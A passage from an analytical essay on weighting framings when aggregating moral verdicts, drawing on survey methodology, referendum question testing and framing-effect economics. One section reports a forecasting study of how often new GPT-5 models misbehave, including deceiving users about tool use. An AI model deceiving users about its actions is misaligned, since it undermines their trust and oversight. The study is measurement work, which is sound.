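This full crossing is itself a weighting. It gives equal weight to each of the 3,916 templates, each of the 212 issues and each of the three forms. Removing the 1,446 repeated templates discarded evidence of which requests are common. The largest group of messages was 36 times the size of the smallest, but issues from both get the same weight. Crossing also creates requests that people may never make, such as one for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the Holocaust.

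Röttger and colleagues moved further from how people actually phrase the question when they chose templates for their experiments. They removed near-duplicate templates, which left 2,475, and drew 1,000 of these at random. This keeps near-duplicates from getting extra weight in the average, but some of them exist because many people write that way.

The annotators also removed words that favoured a side, so the templates no longer show how often users ask for praise or criticism. An average over the three forms would depend heavily on those frequencies. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when given the positive form, and mostly negative texts on 197 when given the negative form. Röttger and colleagues report the forms separately, so the equal weights of one third do not affect their results. The positive and negative forms are also instructions to take a side,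 so a model that follows them is not showing a framing effect.

### The case for usage weights: prediction

Usage weights are the right choice for forecasting how often a model will endorse an option in practice. If the model's answer depends only on the framing, the share of its future answers that endorse the option is V(w), where w_f is the future frequency of framing f. Other weights give the same share only by chance or when their differences from usage are unrelated to the verdicts.

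Williams and colleagues provide the best test of this reasoning, although they measured misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about the use of a tool, rather than moral verdicts. They took real conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

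The alternative was a set of prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused problems before. Both methods predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the selected prompts did so in 7. The forecasts of the rates themselves were usually within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4 they were no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

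Old logs predict less well than recent ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that most of the loss in accuracy occurred where use had changed most. For six types of misbehaviour connected with long tasks and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other types.

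Changes in usage over shorter periods may matter less than expected. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was a factor of 21, but it came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So for ordinary chat, logs from the previous few months may be a reasonable source of weights.

### Does a common wording deserve more weight?

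Weighting wordings by how often people use them can predict a model's verdicts, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right. If a developer uses these weights and finds that a model will endorse an option 62% of the time, they learn how often users will hear an endorsement. That doesn't give them a reason to trust the common wording more than a rare one when judging whether the option is acceptable. People may use a phrase because it is short, because a newspaper used it first, or because it makes an unpleasant act sound harmless.

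Advocates also choose words for their effect. In an unpublished experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, people asked to persuade a listener to take the sure option in the disease problem were more likely to choose the "saved" wording than people asked to argue for the gamble. A campaign can therefore change a usage-weighted verdict just by repeating its preferred wording. If it raises the share of "saved" from 50% to 60%, the average rises from 0.47 to 0.52 and the verdict reverses, even if everyone would answer each wording as before.

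Weighting wordings by how often people use them can bring prejudice into the average. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 Americans a report that girls and boys do equally well at maths, and asked which were naturally more skilled. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which treats boys as the standard, and others read that boys do as well as girls. Roughly 60% of the first group and 30% of the second chose boys. Weighting the two wordings equally puts the average at 45% for boys, but if more than about two thirds of speakers use the first wording, weighting by usage produces a majority for boys. The study asked about ability rather than morality, but the same arithmetic applies to moral verdicts.

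People plausibly answer a question less reliably when its wording is so rare or artificial that it confuses them. This is a reason to leave out confusing wordings, but it doesn't imply that a clear wording used by 60% of speakers deserves twice the weight of one used by 30%.

### When the choice of wording is evidence

Usage weighting faces a deeper problem if people choose their words according to the facts. Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. They call descriptions *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses.

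The argument is a short application of Bayes' theorem. Let C be some relevant fact, and suppose that a speaker who can say "A" or "B" is more likely to say "A" when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Hearing "A" multiplies the odds of C by P("A" | C)/P("A" | not C), which is greater than 1. The speaker must say one or the other, so "B" is less likely when C is true, and hearing it multiplies the odds by a number below 1. Therefore

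P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

A rational listener may then respond differently to the two descriptions, even though each implies the other.

Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers behave this way with a six-sided die. For some people, five sides were black and one was white, and for others the colours were reversed. Each person rolled the die six times and described the result. Among those who rolled black exactly three times, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour on the die, compared with 36% if it was the common one. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than expected.

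If the two kinds of die are equally likely, a listener who cannot see the die but hears the speaker mention "black" can raise the probability that black is the rare colour from 50% to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. Similarly, a doctor who speaks of a treatment's "20% mortality" rather than its "80% survival" may be hinting that the mortality is high for a treatment of this kind.

The disease problem shows some of the same leakage. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programmes, including both deaths and lives saved, and asked which they preferred. Participants then completed sentences describing the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Preference had no such effect on how they described the gamble, for which most people mentioned both outcomes.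 Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary and say they do not know how much of the classic effect such inferences explain.

If wording depends on the facts, a single set of usage weights can give the wrong verdict. Suppose half of treatments are unusually dangerous, and doctors describe 80% of those and 30% of the others in terms of mortality, and the rest in terms of survival. Patients accept a treatment 40% of the time when they hear about mortality and 70% when they hear about survival. Overall, doctors use the mortality wording 55% of the time, so the usage-weighted acceptance rate is 53.5%, a narrow majority. But patients accept the dangerous treatments only 46% of the time and the others 61% of the time, so applying the overall weights to a dangerous treatment reverses the verdict. Averaging over wordings also discards the information about danger that each patient received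 through the doctor's choice of wording.

This matters for equal weights too. In an experiment, researchers usually assign wordings at random, so the wording is not evidence about the case. But participants may not know this, and may respond as if someone had chosen the words deliberately. The spread between framings then comes partly from participants believing different things about the case.

Holmes and colleagues' evidence supports this view but also complicates it. People who were better at working out what a speaker's word order implied were more likely to be influenced by it. But people who identified the key sentences as an influence on them were influenced less, apparently because some noticed the implied stereotype and rejected it. The same hint can therefore shift people's judgments in different directions.

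Some philosophers also ask whether the extra information is part of what the sentence means. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, uses pairs such as "mortality" and "survival" to examine the boundary between what a sentence means and what a speaker conveys by using it. If the information is part of the meaning, the two sentences state different facts and should not be in one wording set as framings of the same case.

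A researcher can reduce the problem by stating the fact that people would otherwise infer. Sher and McKenzie report that in experiments on how people test hypotheses, the wording of a hypothesis affected which evidence people found most convincing, apparently because they took it as a clue to which events were rare. The effect virtually disappeared when the hypotheses were about familiar subjects and the researchers reminded people which events were rare. In a medical case, the researcher would state the usual mortality rate in every framing. If the verdicts then move closer together, the choice of weights matters less, and any remaining gap is more likely to come from the wording itself.

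## Can experts choose the wordings?

In an *expert-designed set*, specialists such as survey researchers or moral psychologists choose the wordings, and often their weights, for balance or coverage. They judge which facts every wording should state and which wordings are too confusing to use, because an analyst cannot settle either question by counting how people speak.

### How specialists build a set

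Much of the practical knowledge about wording comes from opinion polling. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, advises question writers to watch for words that may seem biased or provoke an emotional reaction. In a 2005 survey, 51% of respondents favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide".

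An expert who considers "suicide" loaded can remove that wording, which leaves a bare majority in favour. Another expert might keep both wordings as a balanced pair. With equal weights the average is 47.5%, and the milder wording would need more than six times the weight of the other to restore the majority. Both techniques are standard ways of avoiding bias, yet here they lead to different verdicts. The first expert assumes that the remaining wording, "the means to end their lives", is neutral, though some would call it a euphemism. The second assumes that the two wordings shift answers equally in opposite directions, an assumption also built into Huang's design for "approve" and "oppose".

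Specialists can also put both sides into one question. According to Pew Research Center, less educated and less informed people are more inclined to agree with whatever statement they read, so it is better to offer a choice between two statements. The writer must still choose the alternatives. Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* describes a survey that asked whether President Trump or the Democratic leaders in Congress should take the lead in solving the nation's problems. When another group could also answer "both", 54% did. A question that offers only "right" and "wrong" may likewise hide a common view that an act is permissible but regrettable.

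Specialists can cover the known kinds of framing by listing the features that tend to matter, such as whether outcomes are described as gains or losses, the order of the options and the narrator's point of view, and combining the versions of each feature in every possible way. Four features with two versions each give 2⁴ = 16 framings. But any feature missing from the list keeps a single version, which gets all the weight. For example, Scherrer and colleagues' six forms vary the template and the order of the actions but not the point of view, and changing the point of view altered many verdicts in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment.

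Specialists then check whether people understand the questions as intended. In a *cognitive interview*, people answer a draft question and think aloud or explain how they read it. In such checks for the Electoral Commission's *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010), most participants could vote as they intended, but some took "devolved areas" to mean "deprived areas", and a few who had understood the subject beforehand began to doubt their understanding after reading the question. With language models, researchers can read the reasoning behind an answer, as Elkins and Chun's coders did.

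A *split-sample test* measures the effect of wording directly. Researchers split the sample at random and give each half a different version, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. If there is no major difference, Pew Research Center suggests, both versions probably capture the same opinion, and the weights on them hardly matter. But small samples can miss a difference that matters. With 500 people in each half and answers near 50%, a gap has to exceed about 6 percentage points to stand out from chance. Even when researchers find a gap, the test doesn't show which wording to prefer.

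### Do experts find the same faults?

Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005), in *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, had three American research organisations evaluate the same 83 survey questions about household expenses, transport and the environment. Researchers at each organisation used their own judgment, a checklist of 26 possible problems, and cognitive interviews. The organisations found problems about equally often but agreed only moderately on which questions had them, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.38. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each researcher interviewed only three people. The checklist flagged questions 98% of the time, so a panel that rejected every wording with a possible problem would reject almost all of them.

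The choice of test matters too. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Evaluating Survey Questions*, compared five evaluation methods on 15 questions, in sets of three meant to measure the same thing. The methods often ranked the questions in a set differently. Expert ratings agreed fairly well with error rates from a statistical model, while cognitive interviews agreed better with estimates of whether a question measured what it should.

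Experts can apparently detect real faults, even though they miss many that their colleagues detect. Yan and colleagues cite a follow-up to the three-organisation study in which questions that had looked hard for respondents during testing also caused them many problems in a real survey. None of this evidence concerns moral dilemmas, where experts may also disagree about what to ask.

### Fifteen teams and five hypotheses

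For moral psychology, the main evidence on whether experts converge comes from a much larger project. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, recruited 15 research teams to design short online studies of five hypotheses. Up to 13 teams worked on each hypothesis, and together they produced 64 sets of materials. Three of the hypotheses concerned morality:

- People think better of someone who keeps working without needing the money.
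- A ban by a sports body does more than a legal ban to make people oppose performance-enhancing drugs.
- People who judge acts by rules and duties are happier than those who judge by consequences.

The other two hypotheses were that people admit to automatic prejudices and that negotiators are trusted less when they make extreme opening offers. The teams received each hypothesis as a neutral question and did not see one another's designs.

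Landy and colleagues then randomly assigned more than 15,000 people, in two large samples, to one team's version of each study. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The range was narrowest for the hypothesis about drugs in sport, where effects in the second sample ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question, those two effects would be roughly equivalent to 42% versus 58% in one direction and 56% versus 44% in the other. One team could have concluded that people care more about the law, and another that they care more about the sports body's rules.

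Chance explains little of this spread. When Landy and colleagues repeated all 64 studies with the second sample, the new effects correlated with the old ones at 0.92. Weak designs do not explain it either, since leaving out the 18 sets of materials that other scientists rated lowest hardly changed the overall results. No team got consistently larger effects than the others, so an analyst could not have avoided the problem by hiring the team with the best record.

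A single team's choices matter more when the answer is less clear. For needless work, the average effect in the first sample was 0.33, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.30 across designs. If they follow a bell curve, about one design in seven would have an effect in the opposite direction to the average. For drugs in sport, the average was 0.07 and the standard deviation about 0.20, so on the same assumption more than a third of designs would.

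A single set of materials can also give a repeatable result that occurs only with that set. With both samples combined, all five original findings held up when people saw the original materials. Only two hypotheses had support when the results were averaged over all the teams' designs.

The prejudice hypothesis is the closest to an averaged verdict, because the original test was whether average agreement was above the midpoint of a scale. Agreement was above the midpoint for the original statements, one of which was about "sometimes" having prejudiced feelings that one could not prevent. But the average effect over all the designs was 0.00. Landy and colleagues suspect that words like "sometimes" made the original statements easier to agree with.

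That is a wording effect, but wording alone cannot explain most of the spread in the project, because the teams chose whole designs, including the stories, the comparisons and the way of measuring the answers. Experts who only reworded one fixed case would probably differ less. But the organisers recruited teams through their own professional networks and allowed only simple studies of five minutes or less, which may have made the designs more alike.

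The project also tested whether experts can predict a design's effect. A group of 141 researchers read the materials and forecast the results. Their average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the observed effect sizes and at 0.59 with whether the result was significant in the predicted direction. Some of this success came from recognising which hypotheses were true, but the researchers also predicted better than chance which versions of the same study would give larger effects. However, they greatly underestimated how much the effects would vary. Their average forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.56 for the actual effects.

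This partial foresight could help a panel balance its wordings, but it could equally help a member who wants a particular answer. Experts may also bias the set without meaning to. Landy and colleagues cite an earlier observation that researchers who think moral judgment is intuitive tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think it rests on reasoning tend to use complicated ones in which values conflict.

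### One agreed set

The simplest way to use experts is to have a panel agree on one set of wordings. The panel then decides the weights through discussion, and whoever appoints the panel, writes the first draft or approves the final version has extra influence.

A referendum is the extreme case, because one wording gets all the weight. The 2015 bill for the United Kingdom's EU referendum proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The Electoral Commission (2015), which independently assesses such questions, recommended naming both options in the question and making the answers "remain" and "leave". Voters had understood the original, and the Commission did not consider it significantly leading. But some campaigners and members of the public thought it was biased, and the Commission feared that they might not accept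 the result as legitimate. Its research used interviews and focus groups, which cannot measure how many votes a different wording would change.

The Scottish independence question had gone through a similar process. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports testing "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" on 265 people. Supporters and opponents of independence both thought that "Do you agree" favoured "Yes", although they expected it to sway only the very undecided or easily led. Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which kept the yes-or-no answers. Democratic Audit's *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions for the future conduct* points out that the Commission's later reasoning seems to count against any yes-or-no question, but nobody had raised that concern about the Scottish one.

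An interested party can therefore influence an agreed set of wordings by insisting that one looks unfair, even if it doesn't change any answers. Politicians may have more direct control. In the Welsh case, the Electoral Commission could suggest new wording but not change the substance of the question, and a government minister made the final choice. The specialists had also disagreed about whether the question should emphasise the pace of change or the reduced role of the UK Parliament.

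### A pool of separate sets

Experts can instead work separately, as Landy and colleagues' teams did, and each get an equal share of the weight. If expert k's set gives the averaged verdict V_k, a pool of K experts gives

V = (1/K) Σ_k V_k

An expert who submits 50 near-copies of one wording gains no influence, because the copies split that expert's share. Replacing one expert's entire set of wordings can move V by at most 1/K of the gap between the highest and lowest p_f. With 13 experts and a gap of 50 percentage points, that is less than 4 points.

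The choice of experts determines the weights in a pool, so an interested party would try to influence who is invited. Suppose three experts' sets of wordings give an option 60%, 55% and 30% support. The average is 48%, and the option loses. If the organiser invites a fourth expert who thinks like the first and whose set also gives 60%, the average rises to 51% and the option wins. Duplicate experts can therefore skew the result in the same way as duplicate wordings.

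Drawing experts at random from a list fixed in advance makes this harder. It also lets the analyst estimate how many experts are enough. If verdicts vary across the people on the list with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four experts typically differs from the average of the whole list by about 5 points, and the average of 16 by about 2.5. Someone still has to draw up the list, and a list of moral psychologists may give a different average from a list of philosophers or pollsters.

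### Opposed experts

A third arrangement gives half the weight to experts who favour the option and half to experts who oppose it. Nobody has to be neutral, and each side has a motive to expose the other's tricks. If each side may propose any wording and knows how people will answer, supporters choose the one with the highest endorsement and opponents the one with the lowest, so

V = (max p_f + min p_f)/2

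This average is the midpoint between the highest and lowest verdicts, so a single unusual wording can decide the result. Suppose that almost every wording gives an option between 55% and 65%, but its opponents find one that gives it 20%. The average is then at most 42.5%, and the option loses.

Letting each side challenge wordings that misstate the facts would help, but someone must rule on the challenges. An interested party could also arrange to face a weak opponent or influence which views are represented. If the panel includes only people who think an act is always wrong and people who think it is always acceptable, nobody proposes wordings for those who think it depends on consent.

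### Rejecting wordings that change the facts

Experts can reject a wording because it adds or leaves out a morally relevant fact, which a count of common phrases cannot do. In January 2003, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% did. When Pew added to the question that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. Averaging the two results with equal weights gives 55.5%, which doesn't describe opinion on either question.

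An expert can see that the risk of casualties is part of the case, and that either every wording should mention it or none should. If most people who discussed the war left that risk out, a usage-weighted verdict would mostly reflect wordings that omit it.

A fixed rule cannot easily replace this judgment. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* bars a question from suggesting an answer, particularly by mentioning the presumed consequences of approving or rejecting the proposal. That may suit a referendum, where campaigners can argue about the consequences before the vote. But in the disease problem, the rule would remove the numbers of people who live and die, which make up the whole case.

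But deciding which facts are relevant can itself require a moral position. Some ethicists think that killing someone is worse than letting them die even when the outcome is the same, and others think that only the outcome matters. A wording that blurs the distinction leaves out something important to the first group but is a harmless paraphrase to the second. Training doesn't remove the problem, and the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were swayed by the order of the cases. So an expert's feeling that a wording is neutral deserves less trust than a stated reason that others can check.

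A panel can make its rejections easier to check by still collecting answers to the disputed wordings and publishing those answers with its reasons. Readers can then put the wordings back into the average. If the averaged verdict stays on the same side of the threshold, they can accept it without first settling which facts matter.

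## Can a verdict be reached without choosing weights?

An analyst who finds no weighting convincing can withhold a verdict unless every framing gives the same one, report the results of many weightings, or count only the people whose answers do not depend on the framing.

### Requiring every framing to agree

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose, which is difficult when the choices depend on framing. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed relying only on the choices that do not conflict. By their definition, a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if that person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the framing. When choices conflict, the analyst accepts that the comparison has no clear answer.

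Suppose a student would choose the sure option in the disease problem under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "die" wording. The student then chooses neither programme unambiguously. Probably at least half of the students would reverse in this way, and requiring unanimity across wordings leaves all their cases undecided.

For a group, an analyst can require a majority for the same option under every framing. The disease problem fails this test too. The test is very strict because it is equivalent to requiring that no weighting could change the verdict. In Elkins and Chun's 23-model audit, it would give no verdict for at least 45% of model-dilemma combinations.

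Unanimity can still eliminate some options. If a third programme saved 100 people for certain, presumably nobody would choose it over saving 200 for certain, however the problem was worded. The analyst could drop the third programme and leave the other two unranked.

One person's unambiguous choices also never form a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Offered all three, they could not choose a, because c is available, or b, because a is available, or c, because b is available. But they must choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel prove this for any number of options. The proof does not extend to groups, since majority votes can form cycles even without framing effects.

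Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, divides the procedure into two steps. The analyst identifies the choices that merit deference and then applies unanimity to those choices. Bernheim argues that any rule for ranking options in the second step should meet three requirements:

- The rankings never form a circle.
- If the person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
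- If the person chooses x from a set of options under some admitted framing, nothing else in that set ranks above x.

Only unanimity meets all three requirements. The second requires the rule to rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person chooses y even once when x is available, the third forbids ranking x above y.

Averaging breaks the third requirement. With equal weights, the gamble wins the disease problem by 53% to 47%, even though most people choose the sure option under one of the admitted wordings. Bernheim defends the requirement by arguing that ranking another option above the chosen one treats the choice as a mistake. An analyst who could show this should already have excluded the choice in the first step. A supporter of averaging can reply that evidence against a framing comes in degrees, so a slightly confusing wording may deserve less weight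 than a clear one without deserving exclusion.

Bernheim also doubts that people already have "true preferences" that can be measured. He thinks it more likely that people form an overall judgment only when they need one, and that the context affects how much each consideration counts. If so, two conflicting answers from the same person may both be sound judgments, and their average does not estimate any underlying verdict.

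### Which framings count?

Under unanimity, the analyst still has to decide which framings to admit. An analyst who admits only the "saved" wording will choose the sure option, while one who admits only the "die" wording will choose the gamble. Adding a framing can create a conflict but never resolve one, so even a rare or odd framing can block a verdict.

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations in which people misunderstand their options. They imagine someone who chooses x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is written. If the room is too dark to read the written part, the choice of x is the better guide.

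Bernheim later defined a mistake as a choice that rests on a misunderstanding of the options or their outcomes, and that the person would not make without the misunderstanding. In his example, one investment is $10 that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days, so the two are worth almost the same. If someone values them differently and fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has a reason to ignore that person's choices about the first investment and keep those about the second.

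In the disease problem, an analyst could ask readers of each wording how many people would live and how many would die. If readers of the "saved" wording could not work out that 400 would die, the analyst could exclude their verdicts. But if readers of both wordings answered correctly, the conflict between their verdicts would remain.

A conflict between two framings does not show that either is faulty. Bernheim makes this objection to a 2009 study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, in which shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax. The study assumes that shoppers made mistakes when the tags left out the tax, but its survey found that they knew about the tax. Seeing the tax on the tag may have made them think about different things.

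Taking the verdict that most framings give brings back the problems of weighting. Bernheim and Rangel object that one "cannot simply count" choice situations, because anyone can create more variations of them. Counting how often people encounter each situation instead may give a different answer, and a rare situation may be the one in which people choose best. Bernheim adds that agreement between two of three framings does not discredit the third.

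Letting people choose which framing should decide does not help either, because that choice must also be framed in some way. Bernheim and Rangel see no natural point at which this regress stops. They suggest provisionally marking doubtful situations as suspect and checking whether the conclusions change when those situations are left out.

### Reporting a range

An analyst can also state which weightings are acceptable, calculate the lowest and highest V(w) among them, and give a verdict only if both are on the same side of the decision threshold. Bernheim treats prices similarly. If the price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the framing, he concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. Buying it for $2 is a clear gain and buying it for $6 is a clear loss, but the evidence does not settle whether buying it for $4 is a gain.

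In the disease problem, suppose the analyst accepts any weight on the "saved" wording from the reporters' 40% to the officials' 70%. V then runs from 0.42 to 0.57, so there is no verdict. If the analyst accepts only weights from 40% to 50%, V runs from 0.42 to 0.47, and the verdict favors the gamble.

A range can give a verdict where unanimity cannot. Suppose that an option gets 45%, 70% and 90% under three framings and needs more than 50%. Unanimity fails because of the first framing. But suppose everyone agrees that each framing should get at least 20% of the weight. V is lowest when the first framing gets the remaining 40% as well:

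0.6 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.59

V is highest, at 0.77, when the third framing gets the remainder. The option therefore wins under every acceptable weighting. Any minimum weight above about 7% would give the same verdict, so people can disagree considerably about the weights and still agree on the option.

In general, if each of n framings must get at least a weight of m, the lowest and highest values are

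V_low = nm × p̄ + (1 − nm) × min p_f

V_high = nm × p̄ + (1 − nm) × max p_f

where p̄ is the equal-weight average. With no minimum, these are the lowest and highest frame-specific verdicts, and the method is the same as unanimity. With a minimum of 1/n, both equal p̄.

Someone must still decide the limits of the acceptable weightings. In the disease problem, raising the upper limit on the "saved" weight from 55% to 57% raises the highest V from 0.495 to 0.505, so there is no longer a verdict. Setting limits is easier than choosing a single weighting, though, because people only need to agree on the limits.

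The range also leaves out sampling error. With weights from 40% to 50%, the highest V in the disease problem is 0.47. But with about 150 students per wording, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate reaches 0.52, so the case for the gamble is weaker than it looks from the range alone.

Withholding a verdict can also favour one side. Suppose a hospital adopts a policy only if the whole range is above the threshold, and otherwise carries on as before. It is in effect using the acceptable weighting least favourable to the policy. A hospital that already has the policy, and drops it only if the whole range is below the threshold, is in effect using the most favourable one. The two hospitals could therefore act differently on the same evidence.

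### Counting only consistent judges

A *consistent judge* is someone who would give the same verdict under every framing considered. Weights do not affect the answers of such people, so an analyst could ask what they think and ignore everyone else. The difficulty is that most experiments show each person only one framing. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate the consistent judges' verdict anyway. They make four assumptions:

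- *Frame separability*: the framing does not change which option a person really prefers.
- *Frame exogeneity*: the framing a person sees is unrelated to how that person would answer, as when researchers assign framings at random.
- *The consistency principle*: people who would choose the same option under both framings really prefer it.
- *Frame monotonicity*: if the framing changes people's choices, it pushes all of them in the same direction.

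Let Y(0) be the share of people who choose an option under the framing less favourable to it, and Y(1) the share under the more favourable one. Under monotonicity, people fall into three groups: those who choose the option under both framings, those who reject it under both, and those who choose it only under the more favourable one.

Under the less favourable framing, only the first group chooses the option, so that group's share of the population is Y(0). Under the more favourable framing, only the second group rejects it, so that group's share is 1 − Y(1). These two groups are the consistent judges, and the proportion of them who prefer the option is

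Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

In the disease problem, this is 0.22/(0.22 + 0.28) = 0.44 for the sure option. The table compares it with two other cases. The pension figures come from a large American company that used to ask new employees to join its pension plan and later enrolled them unless they opted out. The last row is invented.

| Case | Y(0) | Y(1) | Consistent judges | Share of them choosing the option | Equal-weight average |
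|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, sure option | 0.22 | 0.72 | 50% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Joining the pension plan | 0.49 | 0.86 | 63% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Invented proposal | 0.60 | 0.95 | 65% | 0.92 | 0.78 |

In every row, the average is closer to one half than the consistent judges' share is. To see why, let c be the proportion of people who are consistent, Y_C the share of them who choose the option, and w the weight on the more favourable framing. Consistent people answer the same way under both framings, and everyone else chooses the option only under the more favourable one. So

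V(w) = c × Y_C + (1 − c) × w

With two equally weighted framings, the inconsistent judges count as evenly split, whatever they really think. This pulls the average towards one half but never past it, so with a threshold of one half, the consistent judges alone always give the same verdict as the average over all judges.

The two methods can disagree when the threshold is higher. If the invented proposal needs 80% support, it fails on the equal-weight average of 78% but passes among consistent judges, at 92%. Goldin and Reck similarly warn that if officials randomly assigned each of two wordings to half the voters in a referendum, the result would move towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority. They suggest that the consistent voters' choices may be the best guide in such cases. But for the invented proposal, this would mean ignoring 35% of voters, which would be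 hard to defend in a real referendum.

In *The Analysis of Survey Data with Framing Effects* (2019), Goldin and Reck argue that when a survey assigns framings at random and pools the answers, the pooled figure "generally does not identify a useful parameter". That seems too strong if the aim is to predict answers to a random mix of framings, but fair if the aim is to find out what people think apart from the framing. Bloem and Rahman are more favourable to randomisation in *What I Say Depends on How You Ask* (2024). They found that the framing of statements could reverse the sign of the relationship between an attitude and other characteristics, and suggest that randomising the framing can help to reduce such bias.

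Using only consistent judges also makes the estimate less precise. By the formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018), the standard error in the disease problem is about 5 percentage points, twice that of the equal-weight average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.54, so a majority of consistent judges might still favour the sure option.

The appendix also covers larger sets of wordings whose framings can be ordered by how strongly they favour the option. The formula then uses only the most and least favourable framings, and people count as consistent only if they would give the same answer under every framing. Adding near-copies of existing wordings doesn't change the result, but adding one extreme wording can. If someone added a wording of the disease problem under which only 10% chose the sure option, the consistent group would shrink from 50% to 38% of people,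 and the share of that group choosing the sure option would fall from 0.44 to 0.26.

### What do the inconsistent people think?

The consistent judges' verdict is not necessarily that of the whole population. Suppose that a share s of the inconsistent people really prefer the option. The share of the whole population who prefer it is then

c × Y_C + (1 − c) × s

This is the formula for V(w) with s in place of w. So, on Goldin and Reck's assumptions, averaging recovers the population's preference when the weight on the more favourable framing equals the share of inconsistent people who really prefer the option. Equal weights are right if the inconsistent people are evenly split. If they have the same preferences as the consistent people, the right weight and the share of the population who prefer the option are both Y_C.

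Without information about s, the data show only that the population's share lies between Y(0) and Y(1). For the disease problem, that range is 22% to 72%.

Goldin and Reck expect consistent and inconsistent people to have different preferences in many cases. People may resist a framing because they have more education or experience, which may also affect what they prefer. They may also think harder when more is at stake for them, and the stakes may be higher on one side of the question.

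One remedy is to compare consistent and inconsistent people who are alike in age, income and other recorded characteristics. Another is to change how easily the framing sways people without changing what they prefer, for example by varying time pressure. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for customers deciding whether a company may use their data. At first, 40% agree when the default is no and 65% agree when the default is yes. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 53% of those favour sharing.

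Suppose that giving customers more time changes the figures to 45% and 50%, so that 95% are now consistent. The consistent group has grown by 20 percentage points, but the share of all customers who consistently favour sharing has risen by only 5, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers favour sharing. Between 45% and 50% of all customers now favour sharing, compared with the original equal-weight average of 52.5%. In this example, the original average and the customers who were consistent at first both gave the wrong majority.

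### When framings push people in different directions

Monotonicity fails if some people react against a framing. Suppose that 10% of students would choose the sure option in the disease problem only under the "die" wording. The formula counts them as consistent, because those who read "die" choose the sure option and those who read "saved" reject it. Without them, 12% of all students consistently choose the sure option and 18% consistently reject it. The true share of consistent judges who choose the sure option is then 0.40, whereas the formula gives 0.44 and the average gives 0.47.

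Without monotonicity, the formula's result is therefore too close to one half. For the pension plan, this means that at least 78% of the consistent employees wanted to join. *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (Goldin and Reck, 2016), an earlier version of the survey paper, notes that the formula's result is still less biased than the pooled average.

The limits on the share of the whole population who prefer the option become much wider. This share can be as low as Y(0) + Y(1) − 1, or zero if that is negative, and as high as Y(0) + Y(1), or 1 if that is greater than 1. It can be anything from 0% to 94% for the disease problem, and from 35% to 100% for the pension plan.

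A majority of people may even prefer the option that loses under every framing. Suppose that 100 people judge a proposal under two wordings:

- 30 would endorse it under both.
- 15 would reject it under both.
- 25 would endorse it only under the first wording.
- 30 would endorse it only under the second.

The proposal gets 55% support under the first wording and 60% under the second. But suppose that 40 of the 55 inconsistent people would reject it if wording had no influence on them. With the 15 who always reject it, that makes a majority of 55 against. Every weighting gives between 55% and 60% in favour, so no choice of weights recovers the majority's real preference. The proposal also passes if it must win a majority under both wordings, and it wins by two to one if only the consistent judges are counted.

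### Do these methods work for moral judgments?

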